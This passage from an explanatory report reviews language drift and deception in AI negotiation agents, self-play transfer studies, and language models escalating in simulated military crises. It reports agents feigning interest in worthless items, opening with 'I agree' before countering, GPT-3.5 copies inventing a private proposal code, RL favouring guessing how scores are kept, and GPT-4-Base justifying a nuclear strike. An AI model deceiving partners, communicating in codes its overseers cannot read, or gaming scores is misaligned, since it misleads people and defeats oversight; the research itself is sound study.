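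The words affect the reward only through the action they lead to, so any code the two agents share can earn as much reward as English. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game with 25 words, one for each possible property of an object. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways to assign the words to the properties, and every one of them could earn a perfect score.

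As in Diplomacy, a human starting point is not enough to prevent drift. Training rewards any change that helps the agent's current partner, which is also learning. Once both have adapted to a small departure from English, the reward gives them no incentive to return to standard usage.

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured drift with a translation game. One agent translated French captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had first learned from translated talks. The researchers then trained them together, with a reward that depended only on the German. They scored each translation by its overlap with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4.

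### Grammar, meaning and variety

Some of the damage was grammatical. For a caption about an old man looking at a table, the first agent wrote a sentence that repeated "table" several times at the end and left out "man", but the second agent still produced the German for "old man".

Words also changed meaning. One pair of agents came to use "punk" for "child". Human captions in one test set mentioned a child 35 times, and the agent wrote "punk" in 15 of those cases. Nothing in its training data linked the two words, so the agents invented this meaning during training.

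A change in meaning is harder to notice when the sentence is fluent and true. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, had a speaker describe one of two pictures so that a listener could pick it out. In one test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the right picture. As the researchers let training change more of both agents, the trained listener's success rose from 88 to 96 per cent, but human listeners' success fell from 92 to 88. Once, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so people had to guess, but the trained listener picked the right one. The two agents had attached some extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps the colour of the hat.

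An agent's language can also lose variety while keeping its grammar and meanings. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) describes a negotiator that used 109 different messages across 200 test scenarios before reinforcement learning and five afterwards. Its average reward rose from 3.75 to 7.61 because it had learned to keep asking for the hat and the ball until its simulated partner gave in.

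### Dividing books, hats and balls

That negotiator played a game from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a study by Facebook's AI research group. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has a private value for each type of item, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each of them. After talking, each player separately records the agreed division. Both score zero if their records conflict or if they give up without a deal.

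"Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues" collected 5,808 dialogues between people and trained a network to imitate them. The network wrote fluently but was too willing to compromise. The paper then used reinforcement learning to improve a copy, which negotiated with the original network. The original stayed fixed because the agents had drifted away from human language when both were trained. After every four updates based on reward, the copy received one update on human dialogues.

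When the agents' language drifted, Facebook's researchers changed the training setup and carried on, since they wanted agents that could negotiate with people. They tested the finished agents on people and published the code. Some newspapers wrongly reported in 2017 that Facebook had shut the agents down for fear of the language they had invented.

Lewis and colleagues also added planning. Before each message, the agent generated ten candidates, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the best expected result. The table gives the agent's average score first and its partner's second, counting failed negotiations as zero.

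| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

In simulation, the agent with both improvements scored nearly twice as much as its partner. Against people it finished only slightly ahead, and its average of 4.6 points was no better than the 4.7 earned by an agent trained only by imitation. When it reached a deal, it averaged 8.0 points to the human's 7.1, but more than two in five negotiations ended without a deal.

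Training against a compliant partner makes an agent too stubborn. Suppose the agent can accept a deal worth 6 points or hold out for one worth 8, at the risk of ending with nothing. Holding out is the better choice if the partner gives in more than three-quarters of the time. The imitation model used as the practice partner usually gave in, so training rewarded the agent for repeating its demands. People, however, often preferred zero points to giving in to an opponent who would not compromise. The agent had correctly learned how to beat its practice partner, but that partner lacked this human reaction.

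The strongest agent also learned to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer, which annoyed people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it was exploiting a pattern in the human data, where such phrases usually came near the end of a conversation and the other side rarely objected. The words were ordinary English, but they no longer signalled agreement. Some agents also pretended to want a worthless item so they could later "concede" it. This trick requires no drift, since it works only if the partner takes the words at face value.

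### The same game with a large language model

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to this task with GPT-3.5, a general language model. They gave it the rules but no example dialogues. In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers kept the dialogues with above-average scores, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the process for up to ten rounds.

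They varied how much the players' interests conflicted. If the items a player receives are worth *X* to that player and the other player's items are worth *Y* to the other, the first player's reward is

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

The original, semi-competitive game has *λ* = 0. A value of 1 makes the game fully cooperative, and −1 makes it strictly competitive.

| Version | Self-play, before training | Self-play, best | With people, before training | With people, best |
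|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Scores are higher in the cooperative game because each player receives the combined total, up to 19 points. Both sets of gains carried over to games with people, even though the researchers had added no human dialogues to keep the model's language from drifting.

Most of the improvement came from learning to reach a valid agreement. Before training, the model often invented items, contradicted what it had agreed to or submitted an invalid proposal. Copies of it playing each other reached a valid agreement in 6.8 per cent of games. After training, they did so in 96.4 per cent of semi-competitive games, and the rate with people rose from 13.3 to 76.5 per cent. In semi-competitive games with people that ended in agreement, scores did not rise with further training.

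Liao and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned high-level negotiating tactics. In about half of the semi-competitive games with people, the trained model missed an outcome that would have made one player better off without making the other worse off. Its dialogues became shorter and used fewer different words, except in the cooperative game, where they became longer and the vocabulary stayed about as varied. Its messages also became more honest, whereas Lewis and colleagues observed deception. The share of messages that misstated the model's values, proposed an impossible division or contradicted an agreement fell from 27 to 6 per cent in the semi-competitive game.

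The strictly competitive version did not improve against GPT-4, a stronger model, even though self-play has its best guarantees in two-player zero-sum games. In this game, either player can avoid a loss by claiming every item, because the proposals will then either conflict, which scores zero, or give that player everything. The value of the game is therefore zero, and a perfect player has nothing to gain from talking.

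The copies nevertheless learned to reach more agreements with each other, using a private code. The rules told each player to submit the items it would receive, but the model learned to submit the items its *opponent* should receive. Suppose two players agree to split three books, two for the first and one for the second. If both reverse their proposals, the first submits one and the second submits two, which still adds up to three. If only the first does so, both submit one, and the deal fails. In preliminary tests, about 95 per cent of this model's games with people ended without agreement.

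Liao and colleagues attribute the code to a shortage of useful examples. Few of the early games ended in a valid agreement, so a handful that succeeded through reversed proposals could influence the next round of training. They suggest that the other versions may have avoided this because ten rounds were too few for the model to adapt to itself, or because a model trained on many people's writing handles unfamiliar partners better. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

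### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to freeze one agent, so that the other has to keep using language its partner already understands. This limits what the pair can achieve, as the translation game shows. The table compares agents trained in several ways. A higher English score means less drift.

| Training | German score | English score |
|---|---|---|
| None on the joint task | 16.3 | 27.2 |
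| English writer frozen | 22.4 | 27.2 |
| Both trained, no constraint | 24.5 | 12.4 |
| Both trained, reward for likely English | 26.9 | 21.6 |
| Both trained, rewards for likely English and for matching the picture | 27.9 | 23.7 |

For the fourth row, Lee and colleagues used a separate language model to estimate how probable each message was as English and added that estimate to the reward. This repaired much of the grammar but did not measure whether a fluent sentence was about the right thing. For the last row, they added a model that checked whether the message matched the photograph the caption described. They saw no swaps like "punk" for "child" in those agents.

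The constraints improved the German too, perhaps because they narrowed the search to codes that already worked fairly well. They also require extra data, and although photographs can show what "child" means, they can't show what "we will consider your proposal favourably" commits a government to.

Another remedy is to keep mixing human data into training, as Lewis and colleagues did, but the weight on that data is hard to choose. In the translation game, Lu and colleagues found that a low weight let the English drift, while higher weights kept it stable but left German scores 0.9 to 3.6 points below those of their own method. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) later reported that the English of agents trained on mixed data suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 training steps, and that a higher weight only delayed this.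 The collapse came when the reward and the human data began to push the network's parameters in opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues' negotiator also lost variety, ending up with only five messages, even though it received one update on human dialogues for every four on reward.

Lu and colleagues proposed *seeded iterated learning*, a method that draws on theories of how languages pass between generations. A copy of the current model becomes the teacher and trains with a partner for reward. The original model, the student, then imitates the teacher's messages for a limited number of steps and becomes the next model. Because the imitation is brief, the student tends to learn the regular patterns in the teacher's messages but not the new oddities. The method raised the German score by 12.6 points without lowering the English score. Unconstrained training raised the German score by 11.3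 points but lowered the English score by 10.2.

However, the method has to run for as long as the agents train for reward. When the researchers stopped it partway through, even after 60,000 steps, the English score fell sharply. The student also became worse at predicting what people write, because it never trains on human text again. Adding human data to the teacher's training reduced this problem and avoided the late collapse.

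A penalty for departing from human language works like the penalty on unusual moves in Diplomacy. In the picture game, people chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time with a speaker trained for reward without the penalty, and 69 per cent with one trained with it. But they chose correctly 78 per cent of the time with the model both speakers started from, which was trained only to write captions. The penalty kept the sentences close to English, but the speaker and its listener still adapted to each other. Replacing that listener with a fixed one trained on human captions raised the penalised speaker's score to 75 per cent.

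Lazaridou and colleagues got better results by keeping the captioning model fixed. The model produced 20 candidate captions, and training changed only how the speaker chose among them. The best such speaker succeeded with people 86 per cent of the time. This approach depends on the captioning model producing a suitable message, which is much easier for a simple picture than for a long negotiation.

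Zhao and colleagues divided the work in a similar way. Their network first learned from human dialogues to turn an abstract code into a reply, and reinforcement learning then changed only its choice of code. This negotiator earned 7.27 points, slightly less than the one that repeated five messages, but it used 202 different messages, up from 58. It asked about its partner's preferences and made different kinds of offer.

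### Negotiation agents in 2026

Recent developers have access to far more fluent models, but several still avoid training both sides freely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters to haggle over products from Amazon. The seller was a fixed copy of the same model, and the software blocked any sale below the seller's cost. If the buyer can pay at most *B*, the seller's cost is *C* and they agree on price *P*, the buyer's reward is

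$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, the buyer earns 0.75 for a deal at $35, zero for no deal, and −1 for an offer above the budget.

The untrained buyer opened close to its maximum price. Over the first 12 training iterations, it learned to open much lower. Over the next eight, its low offers often ended in deadlock. It then learned to make concessions and argue for its price. The trained buyer captured more of the available gain than models over ten times its size, including against stronger sellers it had not met in training and sellers with hostile personas.

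This is a better outcome than the stubbornness seen in 2017. A likely reason is that the seller could not accept a price below its cost, so a buyer that pushed too far got nothing. But a buyer that can persuade language models may misjudge when a person will walk away.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate generated negotiations, then used reinforcement learning against a fixed, stronger model. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gains from trade but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning restored the number of deals but reduced that share somewhat. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance.

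Their software also keeps binding offers separate from conversation. One side names a price and the other accepts or rejects it, so the recorded deal does not depend on how anyone interprets the messages. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) goes further, using fixed rules to calculate every offer and a language model only for the wording. This design prevents reward from distorting the language, but it also prevents the system from discovering new bargaining strategies.

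Drift can still occur in large language models, as GPT-3.5's reversed proposals show. It may now be harder to detect, because a model can write perfect English while its proposals mean something only its copies understand. The 2026 buyers' success is weak evidence that the problem has gone away, because they trained against a fixed partner, which cannot help build a private code. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) comes closer to full self-play by pairing the learner with a frozen copy of its current self. The copy cannot change during a conversation, but later copies include whatever the learner has learned, so a shared code could still develop over many rounds.

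Testing an agent with partners it did not train with can expose such a code. *EpiAgent* (2026) uses this kind of test, called cross-play, on a 3-billion-parameter model that learned bargaining and a simple form of poker through self-play. An agent meant to negotiate with people would need some human partners in the test, since two language models may share habits that no human negotiator has.

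## Whether skill learned in games transfers to other tasks

An agent that negotiates well with unfamiliar partners may still be skilled at only one game. Training a strategist on games depends on *transfer*, which is improvement on one task that results from training on another.

### Four kinds of transfer

The easiest kind of transfer is to a variant of the same game, such as Tic-Tac-Toe on a larger board. Testing this requires variants that change which moves are good, because a program can handle a cosmetic change by playing as before.

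To show that skill transfers to a new game, researchers need to test the trained model on a game that was absent from training and compare it with a model that already makes legal moves. Without that comparison, the trained model may have improved by learning to follow instructions rather than by learning strategy.

Researchers usually measure transfer to general reasoning with questions in maths, science or logic. Almost any practice at step-by-step problem solving may raise these scores, so a fair test compares training on games with the same amount of training on something else.

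The transfer that matters most for a strategist is from games to real conflicts with people. To show it, a study would need human opponents with something to lose, a dispute the model had not practised, and enough repeated encounters for people to adapt. GPT-3.5 got better at a game of dividing items with people after self-play, but it had practised the same game, so only its partners were new.

Playing hide-and-seek helped the agents little on new tasks, even when those tasks used familiar objects. Language models start with far more general knowledge, which is a reason to expect more transfer from them.

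### Self-play in text games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three small games: Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (poker with a three-card deck) and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources they value differently.

One model plays both seats. On each turn it receives a text describing the game, its seat and the current position. It writes its reasoning and then a move, which the software extracts and uses to update the position. At the end of the game, the winning seat gets +1 and the losing seat gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training then applies policy gradient, which was also used to train the Generals.io agent, to everything the model wrote for each seat, including the reasoning.

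The method needs an expected result to compare with the actual one, and this depends on the seat. SPIRAL keeps a running average, or *baseline*, of the results *R* for each seat *p* in each game *G*, and subtracts it from the latest result to get the *advantage*, *A*:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

The constant *α* sets how slowly the baseline changes. Suppose the first player in Tic-Tac-Toe averages +0.4 and the second averages −0.4. A win then has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, who had the harder task. A single baseline for both players would settle at zero, because their results always sum to zero, and training would then reward the first player's text partly for moving first.

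Without separate baselines, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters per response to almost nothing within the first 200 rounds of training, and its scores on reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

### Gains on reasoning tests

The table shows average scores on eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge, before and after self-play on all three games. Base models have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

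| Starting model | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Trained to follow instructions | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Trained to reason | 60.4 | 61.8 |

The gains for base models are large, considering that the games contain no maths problems. Imitating 25,000 games by a larger model helped less than self-play, raising the smallest Qwen model's score to 39.7. Practice against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, also helped less, even though the model's win rate against it rose from zero to 62.5 per cent. The model had learned ways to beat Gemini that were of little use elsewhere.

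To see what reasoning had carried over from games to maths, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in its training, the game-playing model worked through cases one by one in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of maths solutions, which makes sense because few maths problems call for it.

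The two models with more previous training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points, so ordinary training may be able to produce most of the gains that the base models got from self-play.

Tests on games support the same conclusion. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-play version of Qwen3-4B won an average of 59.5 per cent of games across the three training games and three new ones, compared with 18.7 per cent for the base model. But the base model could hardly play, and at Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker it won less often than a player that moved at random. The ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B, which had no self-play training, won 57.6 per cent. On the three new games alone, the self-play model led by more, with about 72 per cent to 66. At Simple Negotiation, the training game closest to a real dispute, the self-play model won 33.2 per cent of games, compared with 46.2 per cent for the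 ordinary version.

### Adding a cooperative game

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) started from a version of Qwen3-4B that could already reason and follow instructions. They replaced the negotiation game with a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. They then tested the model on larger games similar to the three used in training: Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em (a simplified poker, but larger than the training version) and a harder Hanabi.

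The largest performance gain was 28.7 per cent, on Leduc Hold'em. The test games fall somewhere between variants of the training games and new games. The model played against search programs or equilibrium solvers, except in Hanabi, where its partner was a copy of itself.

On seven reasoning tests, training on games improved the model's average score more when it interacted with copies of itself than when it answered alone. Its average when answering alone rose from 60.7 to 62.8, though its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 39.4 to 34.9. The average rose from 72.5 to 76.0 when copies of the model debated each answer, and from 79.1 to 82.2 when they cooperated in a system called AutoGen. Yuan and colleagues think the games taught the model to deal with other agents. They found that fewer of its debates failed because one side ignored the other or strayed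 from the task.

If skill learned in games transfers to other tasks, training on a cooperative game should help most with cooperative tasks. In AutoGen, a model trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative game, beat one trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe, but a model trained only on Kuhn Poker, a competitive game, did exactly as well as the Hanabi model. The most striking single gain, ten points on a maths competition, amounts to three more correct answers out of 30.

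The comparison with fixed opponents is more convincing, since self-play at least avoids the extreme narrowness that training against them can produce. A model that practised Tic-Tac-Toe against a fixed expert became better at Tic-Tac-Toe than the self-play model but worse at Connect Four. One that practised Kuhn Poker this way scored zero on all five other games.

### Games compared with other training data

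All of this work used a handful of games written by hand. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) described a way to generate new ones. A language model writes the rules, and another turns them into code inside a template that handles scoring and hidden information. A model from a different family then writes its own version from the same rules. The software replays both versions with the same random numbers and discards the game if any result differs.

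This produced 26 new games. Together with SPIRAL's three, they form 29 families with 336 verified variants. Of these, 163 change the rules or the size of the game, and the other 173 change only the text description. Some rule changes altered the result of every test game, while others altered only 2 per cent of the results, so success on a variant can be very weak evidence that skill transfers.

Training had two stages. In the first, *distillation*, Qwen3-4B-Base learned to imitate what a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote while playing the games against itself. In the second, Qwen3-4B-Base learned through self-play. The table shows its average score on 13 reasoning tests after different kinds of training.

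| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Distillation from the new games, with the reasoning removed | 28.8 |
| Distillation from SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Distillation from non-game problems | 60.8 |
| Distillation from the new games | 62.5 |
| Distillation from the new games, then self-play | 64.9 |

The most informative comparison is with non-game problems. The same teacher worked through problems in logic, maths and keeping track of objects, and the student imitated the same amount of text, which raised its score by 15.3 points. With games instead of these problems, the gain was 1.7 points larger, and self-play then added 2.4. Most of the total gain of 19.4 points therefore came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, and much of that gain does not depend on games.

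Games did have some advantages. They required no human answers, whereas the non-game problems came from eight annotated collections. Training on games also produced better maths scores (45.7 against 40.6), even though 43 per cent of the non-game data was competition maths. But the result depends on which model is trained. Games beat non-game problems by about three points on two of the other three models and trailed by 5.8 points on Mistral-Nemo.

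Self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points across the four models. Li and colleagues did not compare self-play with a second stage of reinforcement learning on the non-game problems, whose answers a computer can also check. The final score of 64.9 therefore reflects both more training and different training than the score of 60.8.

Adding more families of games helped more than adding more recorded games. With the number of recorded games held constant, the average score rose from 59.1 with four families to 63.5 with 23. With all 29 families, nearly all of the benefit came from the first 1,000 recorded games.

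Of the 13 tests, five cover maths, two academic knowledge, three logic puzzles, and three spatial or tracking problems, such as working out who holds which object after several swaps. None involves conflict with a person or another program.

### Habits that only work in the game

A win shows that a player chose well enough to win, but not why. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that ordinary self-play therefore reinforces game-specific habits ("King beats Queen") as readily as general methods, such as listing the cases and calculating an expected value. Their method, published in April 2026, has GPT-4 read the reasoning and adjust the reward:

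$$A_{\text{mod}} = A_{\text{game}}\cdot\varphi + \beta\,\psi$$

Here *φ* runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the game to 1 for fully abstract reasoning. The second score, *ψ*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts from turn to turn, and *β* is 0.2. Because *φ* multiplies both rewards and penalties, a win or loss through a card-specific habit can count for nothing. Training therefore does less to discourage such habits when they lead to losses.

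In a study that used the same base model and games as SPIRAL, the score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 10 to 20 per cent, and the score on a coding test rose by ten points to 78. The AIME has 30 questions, so the gain there is three more correct answers. If each question is an independent trial, the standard error of that difference is about nine points, nearly as large as the gain.

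Feng and colleagues also ran SPIRAL's published code. It scored 45 per cent on another competition, AMC 2023, below the base model's 50. SPIRAL's developers had reported a rise from 42 to 62 there. Differences in prompts or sampling might explain part of this gap, but results that vary so much on a 40-question test are too inconsistent to show how well self-play transfers. It is also uncertain whether Stratagem's extra gains come from better transfer, because the model learns partly from GPT-4's judgments of good reasoning, an outside source of knowledge that plain self-play lacks.

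Another proposal, *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, April 2026), concerns a more specifically strategic skill, anticipating how an opponent will adapt. Ordinary training treats the other player as fixed during each update. The proposed method adds a term that estimates how a change in the learner's policy would alter the other player's next update, and how that would affect the learner's payoff.

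One study trained models on two word games. In one, a speaker names features of an object, one per turn, until a listener can identify it. In the other, an attacker tries to trick a defender into saying a secret word. The models were then tested on seven standard problems from game theory, including an auction and the division of pirates' gold, so this is the most direct evidence of transfer to new strategic situations in any of these studies.

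Qwen3-14B averaged 64.3 after foresight training. The paper gives the untrained model's average as 51.5, but its seven individual scores average 57.7, so the gain is about 6.6 points rather than 12.8. Imitating example dialogues brought the model to 61.0, and ordinary reinforcement learning on self-play brought it to 62.1, so foresight added about two points. Foresight training also raised the average of a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, but lowered its auction score from 28.9 to 13.3. None of the tests included human participants.

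### From Diplomacy to customer support

A company has reported transfer from Diplomacy to tasks closer to ordinary work. Duffy (2026), in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, says that training the open model Qwen3-235B on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy improved its performance on other games, including Hanabi and Wordle, by over 10 per cent. The model also reportedly did better on Tau2, a test of customer-support conversations, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of industrial operations. Duffy attributes the gains to skills that he says all of these tasks require, namely keeping track of context, handling changing priorities and communicating strategically.

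Duffy runs Good Start Labs, which trained the model and develops games as training data. Every, which published his article, also incubated the company, as it announced in *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games*. These ties are a good reason to look closely at how the company obtained the result, though they do not make it wrong.

Good Start Labs' model card, *Diplomacy RL*, probably describes the same model, since the base model, game and scale all match. The model always played France against six copies of Grok-4-fast that never learned, so the training was not self-play. It earned a reward for gaining and holding supply centres, plus a small bonus for each message it sent while players were planning their moves, and it lost points for malformed tool commands.

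The run covered 3,184 games and stopped after 25 of a planned 240 updates. The average reward rose from 2.2 to 7.0, while the average number of supply centres rose only from 3.9 to 4.9. Part of the increase in reward probably came from the model sending more messages and making fewer tool errors. Good Start Labs did not separately test the model's Diplomacy play during the run, so the figures do not show how well it would play against other opponents.

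The model had 12 tools, including a diary, a rulebook and commands for sending messages and submitting orders. A customer-support agent also has to hold a conversation, look things up and issue valid commands. Practice at these routine skills could explain a better Tau2 score even if the model had learned nothing about strategy. To test whether learning strategy also helped, the company would need to train the same model for the same time on a task that uses the same kinds of tools but doesn't require strategy, and then compare the two versions.

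Training on realistic office work can improve scores on Tau2, the customer-support test. In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026), one round of training in a simulated company raised a model's score on the retail part of the test by 7.4 per cent. Diplomacy would have to produce nearly as large a gain for similar effort to be a good way to train support agents. Even then, a higher score would be little evidence of skill in conflict, because Tau2's customers are simulated and mostly cooperative.

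### New abilities or old ones

The improvements that remain may come from general habits of reasoning that the model learned from games, such as checking each case or considering what the other side will do. Or the games may mainly have brought out abilities that the model had already learned from text but seldom used.

One way to tell them apart is to let the original model try each problem many times. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

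$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem only one time in 20 has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training might raise its single-attempt success rate to 50 per cent without teaching it anything it could not do before. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models given many attempts matched or beat versions trained with reinforcement learning. Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued the same year that models can learn new skills through such training by combining old ones.

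Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the question in chess, where they could control all of a model's training data. They trained small models on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding only completely correct solutions. On easy puzzles, this mostly strengthened correct moves that the model was already most likely to play, but on hard ones it could also make correct moves likelier when they had been almost absent, though it reinforced some wrong moves too.

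Success on the first attempt rose throughout, but in the larger models the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts hardly changed. Models that had studied more human games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Both readings are therefore partly right in chess, and what a model learned from people strongly affects what it can learn from reward. Each puzzle had a single right answer, so the study does not cover the effect of an opponent who is also learning.

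For the text games, the evidence favours the view that most of the gain came from abilities the models already had. Tic-Tac-Toe cannot teach algebra, so the knowledge behind the better maths scores must have come from text. Training on Kuhn Poker alone, which uses only three cards, raised SPIRAL's smallest model to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games. And 1,000 recorded games were enough for nearly all of GameSmith's first-stage improvement, whereas a new ability would probably take longer to learn.

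The first reading still has some support. Self-play transferred better than practice against fixed opponents, and training on a wide range of games transferred better than training on a narrow one. Neither choice would matter much if any small intervention could bring out the same abilities.

Variety may also encourage the less welcome habit of working out what earns reward and pursuing that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including this one. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model.

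Training on more types of games plausibly favors strategies that work in all of them. If a model plays 100,000 games split evenly among ten types, a trick that works in only one type gets practiced in 10,000 games. With 1,000 types, that trick gets practiced in only 100 games, while a strategy that works in every type still gets practiced in all 100,000. This would favor careful thought about an opponent, but it would also favor guessing how the software keeps score. Both skills would improve results in a new game with a score, but only the first would help in a dispute that has no score.

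### An experiment with people

To measure how well skill learned in games transfers to strategic conflict with humans, researchers could train one copy of a language model through self-play on many games and a second copy, for the same amount of time, on non-game problems with checkable answers. A third copy would get no further training. Each copy would then negotiate with people in disputes unlike any of the games.

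For example, two towns might have to share a reservoir during a drought. Each side would receive a private account of its needs and could make promises, threaten to walk away or propose terms not mentioned in the account. The researchers would pay participants according to the outcome for their town and would not tell them which version they faced. Pairs of people would also negotiate the same disputes to show how well a human does in each role.

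The number of negotiations needed for each version is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference of that size and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If scores out of ten vary with a standard deviation of three, a one-point difference requires about 141 negotiations per version and a half-point difference about 565. The larger experiment would involve some 1,700 negotiations, more if the same people took part repeatedly, which is well within the means of an AI company.

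One way to test transfer is to have people compete against three versions of a model: one trained by self-play on games, one trained on non-game problems, and one given neither kind of training. Participants should face the same version several times and be free to compare notes, which would be worth the extra cost because opponents in a real conflict study each other. If the self-play version did better than the untrained one but only as well as the one trained on non-game problems, the games would have added nothing specific to strategy. If it did better than both at first but lost its lead as people got used to it, it would have learned tactics that work mainly on people who haven't faced it before.

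## Language models in simulated diplomatic and military crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary governments and recorded how they handle a crisis. The transcripts show what a developer would get by using such games as training data, because they contain the moves, threats and reasons that a model would learn from. These studies do not train the models, so they cannot show whether practice makes a model a better strategist.

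### Eight nations and 27 actions

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early and much-cited study, used models that are now long out of date. It set up a game between eight fictional nations with partly conflicting goals. In each game, one model played all eight nations, much as in self-play, but it did not learn from the games. A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then described the consequences.

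Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six levels of severity. An action at level *x* adds $2^x - 4$ points to a nation's *escalation score* for the turn. De-escalation scores −2, a neutral action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. The table gives averages over ten games per model, all of which had a neutral start.

| Model | Escalation score per nation per turn | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
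|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher, but going by the published counts, roughly half of its score came from posturing, such as military exercises, whereas nuclear strikes made up more than half of GPT-4-Base's.

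No model significantly reduced its score over the 14 turns, whether the game began neutrally, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. In some games the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps.

### A comparison with national security experts

Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a single crisis scenario. Each model played 80 games in each version of the test. The players advised the American president on a confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Before the second move, they learned that a new AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. People and models played separately, and a team's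 decision in the first move did not change the situation it faced in the second move.

For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the rates were equal.

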